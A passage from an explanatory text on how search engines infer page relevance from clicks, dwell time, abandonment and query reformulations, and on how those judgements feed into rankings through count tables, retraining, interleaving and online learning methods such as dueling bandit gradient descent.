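The new order is C, B, A, the reverse of the order by clicks. A and B look equally attractive to the people who examine them, but B overtakes A because a third of those who click A carry on searching. This time, the 200 people who clicked both pages affect the ranking.

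### Why page C's score is too good

C now leads on only 100 examinations, and it would still have scored 1.00 if a single person had clicked it. Small samples are risky because a few unusual people can decide the result, and search engines have many of them. In the Microsoft toolbar data, 97% of distinct queries occurred ten times or fewer, and these made up about two-thirds of all searches.

Chapelle and Zhang guard against this with a prior, which acts like a few imaginary sessions added to the real ones. Suppose the engine adds one success and one failure to each count. With one real click, C's a and s would both be 2/3, so its relevance would be 0.44 instead of 1.00. With 100 clicks, the prior would hardly matter, and C's relevance would be 0.98.

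The prior deals with a tiny sample, but C has another problem that more sessions of the same kind would not fix. Nobody in the log clicked anything below C, so the rule counts C as examined only when someone clicked it. It doesn't count anyone who read as far as C and disliked it, so C scores 1.00 whatever its quality. The rule also leaves out the 200 people who clicked nothing. If all of them had looked at C and passed it over, its attractiveness would be 100/300, or 0.33.

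The engine could learn more by showing C first in some searches. People who didn't like it would then click something lower down, and those sessions would count against C.

### How well the model works

Chapelle and Zhang first checked whether their model could predict clicks on a page in first place, using only sessions in which that page had appeared lower down. They had 58 million sessions from the UK. The predictions were best with γ at 0.9, which suggests that people are persistent, and only slightly worse with γ at 1.

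One of the UK queries was "myspace", then a popular social network. When the engine put www.myspace.com first, 97% of people clicked it. When it came second, behind the British version of the site, only 11% did. A model based on position alone predicted a click rate of 21% for first place, because a page usually gets about half as many clicks in second place as in first. The new model predicted 95%, because it estimated that hardly anyone had looked past the British site.

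They also ranked pages by estimated relevance and compared the rankings with human editors' judgements. The table shows the scores on 392 queries with γ at 0.9. A score of 1 means the top five pages are in perfect order.

| What ordered the pages | Score |
|---|---|
| Position model | 0.705 |
| Cascade model | 0.730 |
| Attractiveness alone (a) | 0.744 |
| Attractiveness and satisfaction (a × s) | 0.748 |
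| The same, with clicks elsewhere on the page | 0.765 |
| Ordinary ranker with hundreds of signals | 0.795 |

The model came close to the ordinary ranker using only clicks. Its satisfaction component, which relies on where people stopped, raised the score by only 0.004, which could be due to chance. Most of the gain over the position model came from working out which results people had examined.

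Satisfaction mattered more once the model also included clicks elsewhere on the page, such as on advertisements or the link to the next page of results. Leaving satisfaction out of this model lowered the score from 0.765 to 0.756, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Chapelle and Zhang think this is because someone who clicks "next" probably didn't like the last page they visited, while the model without these extra clicks had counted that page as a success.

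The researchers also trained a ranker on the click model's judgements for 420,000 queries. It scored 4% below a ranker trained on editors' labels, and a ranker trained on both scored 2% above the one trained on labels alone. This is strong evidence that click models are useful, especially in countries where a search company has few labels.

The editors and the click model disagreed on 20% of pairs of pages. In some of these, the users seem to have been right. For "bank of america", editors favoured the bank's home page, but most users chose the online banking page. For "travel insurance", however, users tended to click well-known insurers over small specialists whose pages were more relevant. They may have been judging the brand instead of the page.

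### Weighting clicks by time

The click models above ignore how long people stay. Kim, Tong and colleagues (2021), in *Modifying Search Result Ranking Based on Implicit User Feedback*, a Google patent that goes back to an application from 2006, give each click a weight according to its length. Their example weights are:

| Type of click | Weight |
|---|---|
| Short | −0.1 |
| Medium | 0.5 |
| Long | 1.0 |
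| Last, with no earlier click | 0.9 |
| Last, after another click | 0.3 |

The low weight for a last click that follows another click makes some sense, since a person who has already tried one page may be about to give up. Chapelle and Zhang's simplified rule does nearly the opposite, treating every last click as a success.

The engine adds up a page's weights for a query and divides by its number of clicks plus a constant:

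score = weighted clicks / (clicks + S).

The constant S pulls the score towards zero when a page has few clicks. The engine can use the score, or a multiplier based on it, to raise the page in the ranking. The formula compares a page's long visits with its own total visits, so a page low in the list can score well with few clicks. Kim and colleagues describe the measure as relatively immune to the effects of position and attractive titles.

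In the invented log, page A's score depends on how long 200 people stayed on it before going on to B, but the log doesn't record those times. The results below cover short and long visits with S at 0, and short visits with S at 100.

| Page | Short visits to A | Long visits to A | Short visits, S = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

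B beat A under the simplified click model, but here it comes last every time because two-thirds of its clicks came after a click on A and scored only 0.3 each. Whether A or C comes first depends on the length of those 200 visits or the choice of S. None of these numbers is obviously right. A patent also doesn't prove that a company uses the method it describes, let alone these weights.

According to the patent, engineers can choose the weights and time limits by comparing old click records with explicit human judgements of results. An engine that uses this method may therefore need labels to determine how to interpret clicks, although it can then learn from new clicks without them.

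### Does a long visit mean a satisfied user?

The research on this is mixed. Search Engine Land's *Microsoft Paper* reproduces a passage in which Bilenko and White describe two earlier studies. Kelly and Belkin found that reading time did not indicate whether a document was relevant, and that it varied a lot between people and between tasks. Fox and colleagues found that the overall time people spent with a search engine and their number of clicks together indicated whether they were satisfied with it.

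Both findings can be right because the studies measured different things. Kelly and Belkin looked at time spent on a document, while Fox and colleagues looked at whole searches and people's satisfaction with the engine. Together, the findings suggest that an engine should be wary of judging a page by a fixed number of seconds and can learn more from the whole search.

Google's *Modifying search result ranking based on implicit user feedback*, an earlier patent in the same family, handles some of this variation by adjusting the time limits. Someone who searches for "George Washington's Birthday" may need only a moment on a good page, but someone who searches for "Hilbert transform tutorial" may need much longer just to decide whether the page is useful. The limits can also differ between users, since experienced ones tend to click faster. The patent also suggests giving less weight to people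 who almost always click the top result, because they are probably less choosy. These adjustments seem sensible, but each is another guess about what people's behaviour means.

### Searches that end for other reasons

People often stop because they have given up. Suppose 100 people click B and it satisfies 50 of them. Of the other 50, 45 go on to look at C, and half of those click it. That leaves 27 or 28 people who were unhappy with B but never clicked anything else. B would be the last click for about 77 people, so the simplified model would estimate its satisfaction rate at 0.77 instead of 0.50. Most of this error would remain even if nobody quit early, because it comes from people who looked at C and didn't find it worth clicking.

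Others stop clicking because they are about to try different words. Hearst cites a study of one day's AltaVista searches in 2002 in which 52% of users changed their query. She also describes a Google user who tried eight versions of a query about sales of a Harry Potter book. Chapelle and Zhang's sessions contain only one query each, so if this person had clicked one useless page for each version, the simplified model would have counted eight satisfying last clicks. An engine can avoid this by checking whether a related query follows, though it then has to decide which queries are related.

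Interruptions cause a different kind of mistake. If someone finds a good page and leaves it open while at lunch, the dwell time could be an hour. The Microsoft trail rules avoid counting that hour by ending the trail after 30 idle minutes, but they end it on the previous page, so the good page isn't counted as the destination.

Someone planning a holiday may stop searching on Monday night and continue at the weekend. Chapelle and Zhang's sessions end after an hour without activity, so Monday's last click would end the session even though the person had only paused. A longer limit would keep more of these searches together but could also mix in unrelated ones. Such mixing may also explain why the session-trail destinations were inconsistent.

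A slow page can get a long click even if it doesn't help the person. The Google patent measures dwell time from the first click until the person comes back and clicks another result, including the time the page takes to load. If a long click is anything over 30 seconds, a page that takes 25 seconds to load and disappoints people within another ten would get one. A fast page that answers the question in five seconds would get a short click from anyone who then went back to check another source.

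The hardest case is a false answer that people believe. Suppose page A gives the right answer in difficult language and page B gives a wrong answer clearly. If two hundred people try A, get confused, go on to B and leave satisfied, they produce the same log that moved B above A in the click model. An editor who checked the facts could catch the mistake, but the engine can't detect it from these clicks or dwell times, because the users thought they had found the answer.

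## What a search without any click can teach

Someone who leaves a results page without clicking may have read the answer there, or may have found nothing worth opening. Researchers call the first case "good" abandonment and the second "bad" abandonment, but both look the same in the log. Chapelle and Zhang's simplified click model leaves out such sessions, which account for 200 of the 1,000 people in the invented log. Including them can change which page ranks first.

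### Counting the 200 people who clicked nothing

Suppose all 200 people read the whole list and wanted none of the three pages. The engine should then add 200 examinations to each page and leave the click counts unchanged. In the simplified model, a page's relevance is its last clicks divided by its examinations.

| Page | Examined | Clicked last | Relevance | Relevance without these 200 people |
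|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 400 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B | 600 | 300 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| C | 300 | 100 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The order changes from C, B, A to B, A, C, with page C falling furthest.

Perhaps only some of the 200 read to the bottom and found nothing. The log doesn't record how many did. If n did, and the engine leaves out the rest, A's relevance is 400/(800 + n), B's is 300/(400 + n) and C's is 100/(100 + n). B overtakes C when n passes 50, and A overtakes C when n passes 133.

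The correction would be badly wrong if these people had read the answer on the results page. Suppose they all found it in the short extract from page A. They would then count as successes for A, raising its relevance to 600/1,000, or 0.60, compared with 0.40 when they are treated as failures. B and C would go back to 0.75 and 1.00, because none of these readers had a reason to look at them.

Unhappy users may not have read the whole list either. Abualsaud (2021) gave people questions to answer and varied the position of the one relevant page in the results (*Users, Queries, and Bad Abandonment in Web Search*). People abandoned more often as the results got worse, and they decided quickly. Eye tracking suggested that they left mainly because they hadn't seen the relevant result, since people who did see it were very likely to click it. If the 200 people in the invented log looked only at A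 before giving up, A would fall to 0.40, but B and C would keep their scores and the order would stay C, B, A.

An engine can still learn a lot about its results from abandonment. Abualsaud describes a 2014 experiment by Wu and colleagues in which about 42% of people abandoned their query when only the top result was relevant, compared with 13% when the top three were relevant and 1.6% when the top five were. However, Wu and colleagues had asked people to find relevant documents, so nobody could finish the task just by reading the results page, as many people can in ordinary use.

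### How often the results page is enough

Engineers had generally treated abandonment as a bad sign until three Google researchers examined some abandoned queries by hand. For *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) drew random samples from one week of Google's logs in autumn 2008. They counted a query as abandoned only if no click or further query followed within 24 hours. They took 400 abandoned queries from phones and 400 from computers for the United States and Japan, and 1,000 of each for China.

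The logs didn't record what people wanted or whether they got it, so the researchers had to judge from the query. They first considered whether an ideal results page could meet the need without a click. It could for "1 USD in GBP", but not for "free ringtones", because the searcher presumably wanted to download something. The table gives the share of abandoned queries that such a page could have answered, including those the researchers were unsure about.

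| Country | Phones | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These shares are upper bounds on good abandonment, because Google's real results page often lacked an answer it could have shown. For example, someone who searched for "taxi fare nyc from la guardia" wanted a single number, but the page didn't have it. Li and colleagues checked the real pages and found that the answer was clearly or possibly there for an average of 70% of the answerable phone queries and 56% of the answerable computer queries. This suggests that, averaged over the three countries, roughly a third of abandoned phone queries and a seventh of abandoned computer queries may have been good abandonment.

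Judging a search without a click by its query alone can mistake a successful search for a failed one, or the reverse. While watching a team called IUPUI play basketball, one of the researchers searched for the name on his phone. The study's rules would treat this as a search for the university's website, so leaving without a click would count as a failure. But he only wanted to know what the letters stood for, and he found that on the results page.

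In the Chinese samples, about a quarter of the answerable abandoned queries on computers were for a local address or phone number, but on phones, where such searches ought to be common, fewer than 3% were. Google's results often answered these queries poorly, and Li and colleagues suggest that phone users may have given up on kinds of search that had failed them before. If so, the log would have contained fewer of these failed searches as people stopped trying them.

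The exact shares are of limited use now, because opening a web page on a phone in 2008 was slow and awkward, which gave people a reason to ask questions they could answer from the results page. But the study established that an engine that counts every abandoned search as a failure will penalise some of its best results pages.

### Asking people why they left

People who abandon a search know more about it than a judge does, at least for a short while. *Leaving So Soon?* (2012) combined a survey about past searches with a method that collected people's reasons at the moment they left. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one in five abandonments had nothing to do with satisfaction or dissatisfaction.

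If the same share held in the invented log, 40 of the 200 clickless sessions would be no evidence about the pages. For the order to become B, A, C, at least 134 of the other 160 people would need to have read everything and found nothing. That seems like a lot, because Li and colleagues thought a results page could answer many abandoned queries.

Asking at the right moment matters because people forget. Chuklin and de Rijke (2016), in *Incorporating Clicks, Attention and Satisfaction into a Search Engine Result Page*, cite the earlier researchers' argument that even the person who typed a query has trouble explaining later why they abandoned it. They therefore had 12 volunteers do their normal searches through a program that recorded clicks and cursor movements and sometimes asked how the search had gone as they left the results page. Getting good labels this way is slow, since the volunteers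 shared 2,334 searches but only 243 came with a rating.

Chuklin and de Rijke also asked paid raters whether the text shown for each result answered the question, and separately whether the full page did. The two sets of judgements had almost no correlation (0.085, where 1 is perfect agreement). A ranker that has learned to find good pages may therefore have learned very little about which results will satisfy people who don't click.

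Their model gives credit for both. It estimates the total benefit of a results page as

benefit = sum of [P(examined) × value of the text shown] + sum of [P(clicked) × value of the full page],

with each sum running over all the results, and then converts the total into a probability that the user was satisfied. Someone who clicks nothing can still get a high score by reading a good extract or a weather box. The model predicted people's reported satisfaction better than existing models based on clicks alone, though with so few volunteers this is only a modest test.

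In the same study, 42% of the raters who said they would find the full page useful wanted to confirm something they had already read in the extract. So a click doesn't necessarily mean that the searcher failed to find the answer on the results page.

### Touch, reading time and the cursor

Asking people whether they were satisfied isn't practical for billions of searches, so researchers have tried to predict it from what people do on the results page. Phones are useful for this because only part of the page fits on the screen. In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (2016), Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues inferred swipes from changes in the visible part and estimated how long people spent reading each item.

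The estimate of an item's reading time multiplies the time each view stayed on the screen by the share of that view the item took up, then adds the results. If an answer box filled half the screen for six seconds and then a quarter of it for four seconds, it would get 3 + 1 = 4 seconds of reading time.

They tested this on two sets of clickless queries. The first had 461 usable queries from 60 people, mostly young and with a computer science background, who did five small tasks such as finding a celebrity's hair colour. For the second, the researchers sampled queries from a digital assistant's logs and paid judges to guess whether the user was satisfied, based on a picture of the results page and the queries before and after. This set had 3,489 usable queries, and the first two judges agreed 73% of the time.

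The table shows how often each method correctly separated satisfied users from dissatisfied ones.

| Method | Queries from the tasks | Queries from the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Treat every clickless query as a failure | 68% | 55% |
| Treat it as a success unless the person reworded it | 61% | 53% |
| Query and session information | 73% | 64% |
| Touch and reading time | 70% | 64% |
| All of these signals | 75% | 68% |

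The best result, 75%, is only seven points above the crude rule of counting every clickless query as a failure. That rule does well on the task data because two-thirds of those queries were failures, but it never identifies a success, so it can't help an engine find good abandonments. The optimistic rule found 93% of the successes in the task data, but fewer than half of the queries it labelled as successes were correct.

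The labels for the task data are also somewhat suspect. Participants rated each task as a whole, not each query. If they were satisfied, Williams and colleagues counted the final query as a success and every earlier one as a failure. A reworded query was therefore a failure by definition, so rewording had the strongest correlation with dissatisfaction, at 0.35. On the log data, where judges labelled each query separately, the correlation was only 0.15. Touch and reading time are therefore probably a little more useful, relative to session information, than the task results suggest.

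The total time people spent on the results page had no significant correlation with satisfaction in either dataset. Time spent reading an answer box, relative to its size, correlated weakly with satisfaction (around 0.1). Long swipes and more time with ordinary results in full view tended to go with dissatisfaction, presumably because those people were still searching.

On a computer, cursor movements offer similar hints. Brückner, Arapakis and Leiva trained a neural network on the cursor's positions and their timing, with no information about what was on the page (*Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements*, 2020). They had 107 recordings from people who had looked up a simple fact on Yahoo, such as Brad Pitt's age, and left without clicking. Yahoo had shown each of them a panel of facts beside the results. The researchers classed 77 recordings as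 good abandonment because the person said they had noticed the panel and found it useful, and the other 30 as bad.

Given one good and one bad abandonment, the network scores the good one higher about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler program using ten measurements, such as the number of scrolls, reached 61%, so the network's advantage could easily be chance. The labels also wrongly count a search as a failure when the person found the answer in an ordinary extract and ignored the panel.

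Some satisfied users never move the mouse. Chuklin and de Rijke saw people convert currencies without touching it, then report that they were satisfied. An engine that treated a still cursor as a sign of boredom would misjudge these searches.

### Bing's attempts to count good abandonment

Microsoft uses A/B tests to decide whether to release changes to Bing, so it needed a way to handle searches without clicks. If the tests measure success by long clicks, adding a box that answers people's questions will look like a mistake, because fewer people will click.

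In *No Interaction as Indicator of Search Satisfaction*, Machmouchi describes three approaches that Bing tried. Its engineers first treated the presence of certain elements on the page as a sign of success. They then combined offline and online methods to identify good abandonment, and finally moved to a method that relies entirely on users' behaviour across a search session.

Williams and colleagues found that adding page features, such as the presence of a weather box, to their classifier raised its accuracy from 75% to 78% on the task data and from 68% to 70% on the log data. They left these features out of the main version because they warn that if a weather box counts as a sign of satisfaction, a system can learn to show weather boxes everywhere and improve its score without helping anyone. More generally, a signal that the engine controls can become worthless once the engine optimises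 for it, even if it was accurate when engineers first measured it.

Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*, added a machine-learned estimate of good abandonment to a measure of search success. The estimate used records of which parts of the page were on the screen. In an experiment on real traffic from millions of users, counting good abandonment had a significant effect on how the measure performed. The test was much larger than the laboratory studies, but even that much traffic doesn't show which individual users were satisfied.

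*Beyond Success Rate*, from a related Bing project, proposes scoring a session by adding up the user's actions and the time spent on each, rather than sorting searches into successes and failures. Each action counts for or against the engine. For sessions from Bing's logs, this total tracked satisfaction ratings better than a simple success rate did.

These measures help engineers choose between versions of an engine, but researchers have also used abandonment to change the ranking itself. *Context-Aware Web Search Abandonment Prediction* (2014) describes a classifier that predicts whether an abandonment was good or bad from the query, earlier abandonments and other behaviour in the same session. This context made it 22% more accurate than the best previous classifier, and using its predictions in ranking significantly improved the relevance of the results.

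Most of this work still depends on the user or a paid judge to label whether a search was satisfying, and a classifier trained on those labels will repeat any mistakes in them.

### When people reword the query

A clickless query is easier to interpret if another query follows it. Someone who types "jaguar", clicks nothing and then types "jaguar car" probably meant the car the first time. The European Commission uses "jaguar" as an example in its decision on sharing Google's search data with competitors. According to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026), the Commission reasons that if many people enter one query, click nothing and then enter a similar one, the second query would make a useful suggestion.

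An engine can also learn about its ranking from such a pair. In *Query Chains* (2005), Radlinski and Joachims used that name for a series of queries that express the same need in different words. Under one of their rules, if a person clicks nothing, rewords the query and then clicks a page, the engine should prefer that page, for the first query, to the top two results it showed. The rule uses only the top two because those are the results people usually look at.

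Suppose the engine answers "jaguar" with pages about the animal. People interested in cars click none of them, then search for "jaguar car" and click the manufacturer's website. The engine can infer that, for these people, this website was a better answer to "jaguar" than the top two pages it showed. It can learn this even if it never showed the website for "jaguar", which it couldn't do from clicks on a single results page. On a live search engine, rankings that Radlinski and Joachims trained with such sequences of searches, called query chains, beat rankings they trained without them.

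This inference depends on correctly identifying that both queries express the same need. Someone who searches for "weather paris" and then "weather rome" without clicking was probably satisfied with both forecasts. If they then clicked a page, the rule above would count it as a good answer to the first query. The engine could avoid this by checking whether people changed one place name to another, but similar problems come up with products, dates and sports teams.

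Spelling correction can work from the same kind of pair. The program looks for people who type a query, click nothing, and soon type another query that differs by a letter or two and click a result. If many people change "unfortuanatly" to "unfortunately" and hardly anyone makes the reverse change, the second spelling is probably right. The program needs no dictionary, so it can also learn the names of new products and people.

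However, Li and colleagues found that some people type a word just to check its spelling. They read the correction on the results page and leave without typing it. If the engine automatically searches for the right spelling, people also have no reason to retype it, so the log stops recording the pairs of misspelled and corrected queries that the program learned from.

### Searches that end at an AI-written answer

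Many results pages now begin with a short summary that a language model has written from web pages. These summaries can answer questions that were too complicated for a weather box or an extract, so people have less need to click. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 adults in the United States. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI-written summary. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to results pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one.

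Some of this gap may exist because Google showed summaries more often for long queries and questions, which might have led to fewer clicks anyway. People were also more likely to end their browsing after seeing a summary, at 26% of visits compared with 16% without one. This could be good abandonment, but people could also have given up or believed a wrong answer.

Summaries remove clicks unevenly, because people with simple needs are the most likely to stop at the summary. A busy engine has so many clicks that an even loss wouldn't matter much. Suppose the engine in the invented log adds a summary based on page A, and it satisfies 300 of the 400 people who used to click only A. Everyone else behaves as before. Page A is now the last click in only 100 of the 500 sessions that contain a click, so its relevance in the simplified model falls from 0.50 to 0.20. B stays at 0.75 and C at 1.00. Page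 A is as useful as before and now supplies the answer that most people read, but the engine's evidence about it comes mostly from people who wanted something more.

An engine therefore needs to record more than clicks. The Commission's decision requires Google to share several other signals, including how long each item was in view, how long the cursor hovered over it and whether the user expanded it. PPC Land reports that companies rated the importance of time spent on the results page at 4.2 out of 5. The Commission notes that a long time on the results page can be the best available sign of satisfaction with direct answers and fact panels, because there may be no click to measure.

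That claim is reasonable for a page with a direct answer at the top, but it is a poor general rule. Williams and colleagues found that total time on the results page was uninformative, since people reading an answer and people searching in vain could both take a long time. The time the answer itself was on the screen was a little more informative.

Reading time needs adjusting for the answer's length. At 240 words a minute, a 200-word answer takes 50 seconds to read. Somebody who leaves after five seconds can't have read it all, though the opening sentence may have been enough. If an engine rewarded total reading time, it would favour long answers that bury the useful part over short ones that start with it.

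Follow-up questions are more informative because people put their needs into words. Someone who reads an answer about Java and replies "I meant the island" has told the engine what went wrong. If they ask "which month has the least rain?" instead, that suggests the answer was good enough to build on. In ordinary search, a second query on the same subject often means that the first one failed. A follow-up is much weaker evidence of failure in a conversation, where people expect to continue, so the engine has to interpret what they say instead of counting their questions.

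Copying is a clearer sign that somebody found a use for the text. A person who copies a recipe or a line of code probably intends to use it, although they may want to check it elsewhere or make fun of it with a friend. The absence of copying means very little, since people can remember a simple fact, such as the height of a mountain, without copying it.

None of these signals is enough to tell which web page deserves the credit. If a summary combines facts from pages A, B and C, and a satisfied reader clicks nothing, the engine gets some evidence that the summary worked but almost none about how to rank the three pages.

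## How the judgements change the ranking

Once an engine has estimated which pages are good, it can reorder its results by keeping a table of counts, retraining its model periodically, or updating the model during use. A table changes the results only for queries that people have already typed, while a change to the model's weights can affect every query.

### A table of counts

If we assume the 200 people who clicked nothing in the invented log read the whole list, the estimated relevance is 0.40 for page A, 0.50 for B and 0.33 for C. Suppose the engine stores each value in a row of its table and adds it to the ranking model's score for that page.

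| Page | Model's score | Value from the table | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 0.40 | 2.40 |
| B | 1.95 | 0.50 | 2.45 |
| C | 1.50 | 0.33 | 1.83 |

B now comes first. The change takes effect as soon as the engine updates the rows, and an engineer can see there that B moved because it was the last click for 300 of the 600 people who examined it. If those clicks turn out to come from a robot, deleting the row reverses the change without affecting any other query.

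The table has no rows for a new query, so the engine has to rely on the model alone. This is common because many searches are for rare queries, whose rows would often be empty or nearly empty.

New pages have a similar problem. Suppose a page D appears with a model score of 2.10, the highest of the four. Because the table has no data for D, it ranks below A and B, so fewer people will see it and its row will fill slowly. The engine could start D with a typical value, such as 0.40, which would put it first at 2.50, though both 0.40 and zero are guesses.

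*Differentiable Unbiased Online Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2018) describes the same trade-off among methods that learn during use. Learning the best list for each query separately may need less data, but what the program learns about one query doesn't help with other queries.

### Retraining on the log

A retrained model can apply what it learned from one query to another because it learns from the pages' features. The training program looks for the weights that give the smallest total error on the logged sessions. Inverse propensity weighting is one way to measure that error.

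Moon, Dupret and colleagues (2010), in *User Behavior Driven Ranking without Editorial Judgments*, used a different error measure, based on whether the search succeeded. Their model gives each page a utility, u, and assumes that utilities add up as a person clicks:

P(success by this click) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u₀ + sum of u for the pages clicked so far)),

where u₀ is a constant. The error for each click is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, so confident mistakes cost the most.

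Suppose someone clicks A, then B, and stops, and the engine counts only the last click as a success. With u₀ = −1 and utilities of 1 for A and 2 for B, the model predicts success with probability 0.50 after A and 0.88 after B. The error is −ln(0.50) − ln(0.88), or about 0.82. Lowering A's utility to 0.5 and raising B's to 2.5 reduces the error to 0.60. The program repeats such adjustments until it can no longer reduce the total error over all sessions.

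Moon and colleagues tried this in two ways on 1.8 million sessions from Yahoo's local search engine, which people used to find businesses such as restaurants and florists. First, they estimated a separate utility for each pair of query and page, which produces something like a table of counts, and then trained a ranker to reproduce those utilities from more than 500 features. In the second method, they replaced u in the formula with a function of the features and trained that function directly.

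The results were compared with the hand-tuned ranker that had collected the clicks, using editors' labels for scoring. Direct training improved the score by 1.9%. Estimating utilities and then training on the order they implied improved it by 4.9%, but training on the utilities' exact values lowered it by 1%, possibly because utilities estimated separately for each query aren't on a common scale. A ranker trained on editors' labels did best, with a gain of 7.9%.

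The result was different with real users. Moon and colleagues sent part of the live traffic to the best behaviour-trained ranker and part to the label-trained one. The behaviour-trained ranker got more clicks at every position, including 3.4% more at the top. This is encouraging, but a ranker trained on clicks might get more of them by choosing attractive results, even if they aren't more useful.

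Retraining can't solve the problem of pages the engine never shows. Each term in the error comes from something a user did, so page D contributes nothing if it never appeared. The new model will still score D from its features, and the score may be good if D resembles pages that people liked. But if the old ranker never showed pages of under 100 words, even a longer log from that ranker would contain no evidence about them, and the program could score them high or low without changing its error.

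### Merging two rankings into one list

*Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) points out that a program learning from logs has to use biased data because it had no control over which results people saw. The paper proposes letting the program choose what to show and learn from the response. To do this, the program needs a way to tell which of two rankers people prefer.

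Interleaving merges the two rankings into one list and credits each click to the ranking that supplied the page. In a common version, the program builds the list in rounds. In each round, it tosses a coin to decide which ranking goes first, then takes the highest unused page from each ranking in turn.

Suppose the old ranking is A, B, C, D and the new one is B, D, A, C. If the new ranking goes first, it supplies B and the old one supplies A. If the old ranking goes first in the next round, it supplies C and the new one supplies D. The user sees B, A, C, D. Clicks on B and D count for the new ranking, and clicks on A and C count for the old one.

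One click is weak evidence, but over many searches the coin tosses give both rankings an equal share of the better positions. Each person also sees results from both, so differences between people matter less than in an A/B test. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* reports ten experiments on real shoppers in which a version of interleaving was 60 times as sensitive as A/B tests. Interleaving has had plenty of testing on real people. *Interleaved Online Testing in Large Scale Systems* reports as many as 75 large experiments on shopping searches.

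### Dueling bandit gradient descent

Yue and Joachims turned these comparisons into a learning method called dueling bandit gradient descent. If w is the list of the ranker's current weights, the program does the following for each query:

1. It picks a random direction, u, of length 1 and creates a candidate ranker with weights w + δu.
2. It interleaves the current and candidate rankings and shows the combined list.
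3. If the clicks favour the candidate, it changes the current weights to w + γu. Otherwise it leaves them alone.

δ (delta) sets how far the candidate's weights are from the current ones, and γ (gamma) sets how far the current weights move in the same direction if the candidate wins. For example, a ranker might give matching words a weight of 0.60 and freshness a weight of 0.30. If the random direction is (0.6, −0.8) and δ is 0.5, the candidate's weights are 0.90 and −0.10. If the candidate wins and γ is 0.1, the current weights become 0.66 and 0.22.

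The program will sometimes move in the wrong direction because clicks are noisy. But if one candidate wins 52% of its comparisons and the candidate in the opposite direction wins 48%, the program will step in the better direction slightly more often. Yue and Joachims prove that, on average, the steps follow the slope of users' preferences, after some smoothing. Progress can still be slow because a random change to hundreds of weights will usually improve some things and make others worse.

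The method was tested on Microsoft search data with 367 features and 1,000 training queries. The program drew the winner of each comparison at random, with odds that depended on how well the two rankings matched human labels, so the test involved no users or simulated clicks. With 100 queries for each comparison, the final ranker scored between 0.557 and 0.595 across the reported step sizes, where 1 is a perfect order.

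### The price of exploration

Every candidate ranking is a form of exploration, and some people will get worse results because of it. Researchers measure this loss as regret, which is how much worse the engine did than if it had used the best option from the start.

Suppose page A satisfies 50% of the people who type a certain query, and the engine expects 10,000 more searches for it. A new page might satisfy 60% or only 30%. The engine can ignore the new page, or put it first for 200 searches and then keep whichever page did better. The table shows the regret as the number of satisfied people lost, assuming the engine can measure satisfaction and draws the right conclusion from the test.

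| Choice | New page satisfies 60% | New page satisfies 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Never show the new page | 1,000 | 0 |
| Test it on 200 people | 0 | 40 |

If both possibilities are equally likely, the test is clearly worth it. With only 300 searches to come, it isn't worth it, because a good page could gain at most 30 satisfied people and a bad one would still lose 40. The test would also be a mistake if only one new page in a hundred were good. So exploration makes most sense for common queries and promising pages. The total also doesn't show whether exploration is fair, since the 40 people who get a bad result may not be among those who benefit later.

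To calculate the regret from each search, Yue and Joachims take the share of users who would prefer the best ranker to the current one and the share who would prefer it to the candidate, subtract one half from each, and add the results. If the shares are 60% and 55%, the search adds 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 to the total regret.

Under certain assumptions, total regret provably grows no faster than the number of searches to the power of 3/4. The upper limit on average regret therefore falls over time, but slowly, and cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many searches.

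However, the guarantee doesn't cover linear rankers, the simplest kind, which add up weighted features. The proof assumes there is a single best set of weights, but Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2019) note in *Optimizing Ranking Models in an Online Setting* that doubling every weight in a linear ranker leaves the order of the pages unchanged, so no single set is best. The proof also assumes that a tiny change in the weights makes only a tiny difference to quality. This fails when the weights are near zero, where two rankers with almost identical weights can order the pages quite differently.

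### Learning from pairs of pages

Interleaving tells the program which ranker did better but not which pages made the difference. Pairwise differentiable gradient descent, which Oosterhuis and de Rijke introduced in 2018, compares the pages directly. It needs no candidate ranker, because it gets its variety by turning the scores into probabilities:

P(page comes first) = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all the pages.

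The program chooses the first page at random with these probabilities, then chooses the second from the remaining pages in the same way, and so on. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, A comes first 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%. With scores of 8, 4 and 0, A comes first 98% of the time. The engine therefore explores a lot when the scores are close and very little when one page is far ahead. Another method in the 2018 tests explored by inserting random pages, which Oosterhuis and de Rijke think is why its users got much worse results during training.

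When someone clicks a page, the program treats every page above it and the one just below it as seen. It records the clicked page as preferred to the unclicked ones in that range. If the engine shows A, B and C and the person clicks only B, the program records B as preferred to both A and C. It then changes the weights according to how the pages differ, so if B is fresher than A, the weight on freshness increases.

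As with the clicked-over-skipped rule, comparisons like these can depend heavily on the displayed order. The program corrects for this by asking how likely it was to show the same list with the two pages swapped:

weight = P(swapped list) / [P(shown list) + P(swapped list)].

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the engine shows A, B, C in 49% of searches and B, A, C in 22%. A preference for B over A from the first list gets a weight of 0.31, and a preference for A over B from the second gets 0.69. Multiplying each weight by how often its list appears gives 0.15 in both cases. If A and B are equally good, the two preferences therefore cancel out on average, even though the engine shows A above B more often.

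Oosterhuis and de Rijke proved that the average update for every pair of pages points towards the one users prefer, provided that users behave in certain reasonable ways, such as being more likely to click the better of two pages in the same position. Ai and colleagues call the method only "partially unbiased". Even if the average update for every pair points the right way, some pairs can have too much influence on the total update.

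### How the two methods compare

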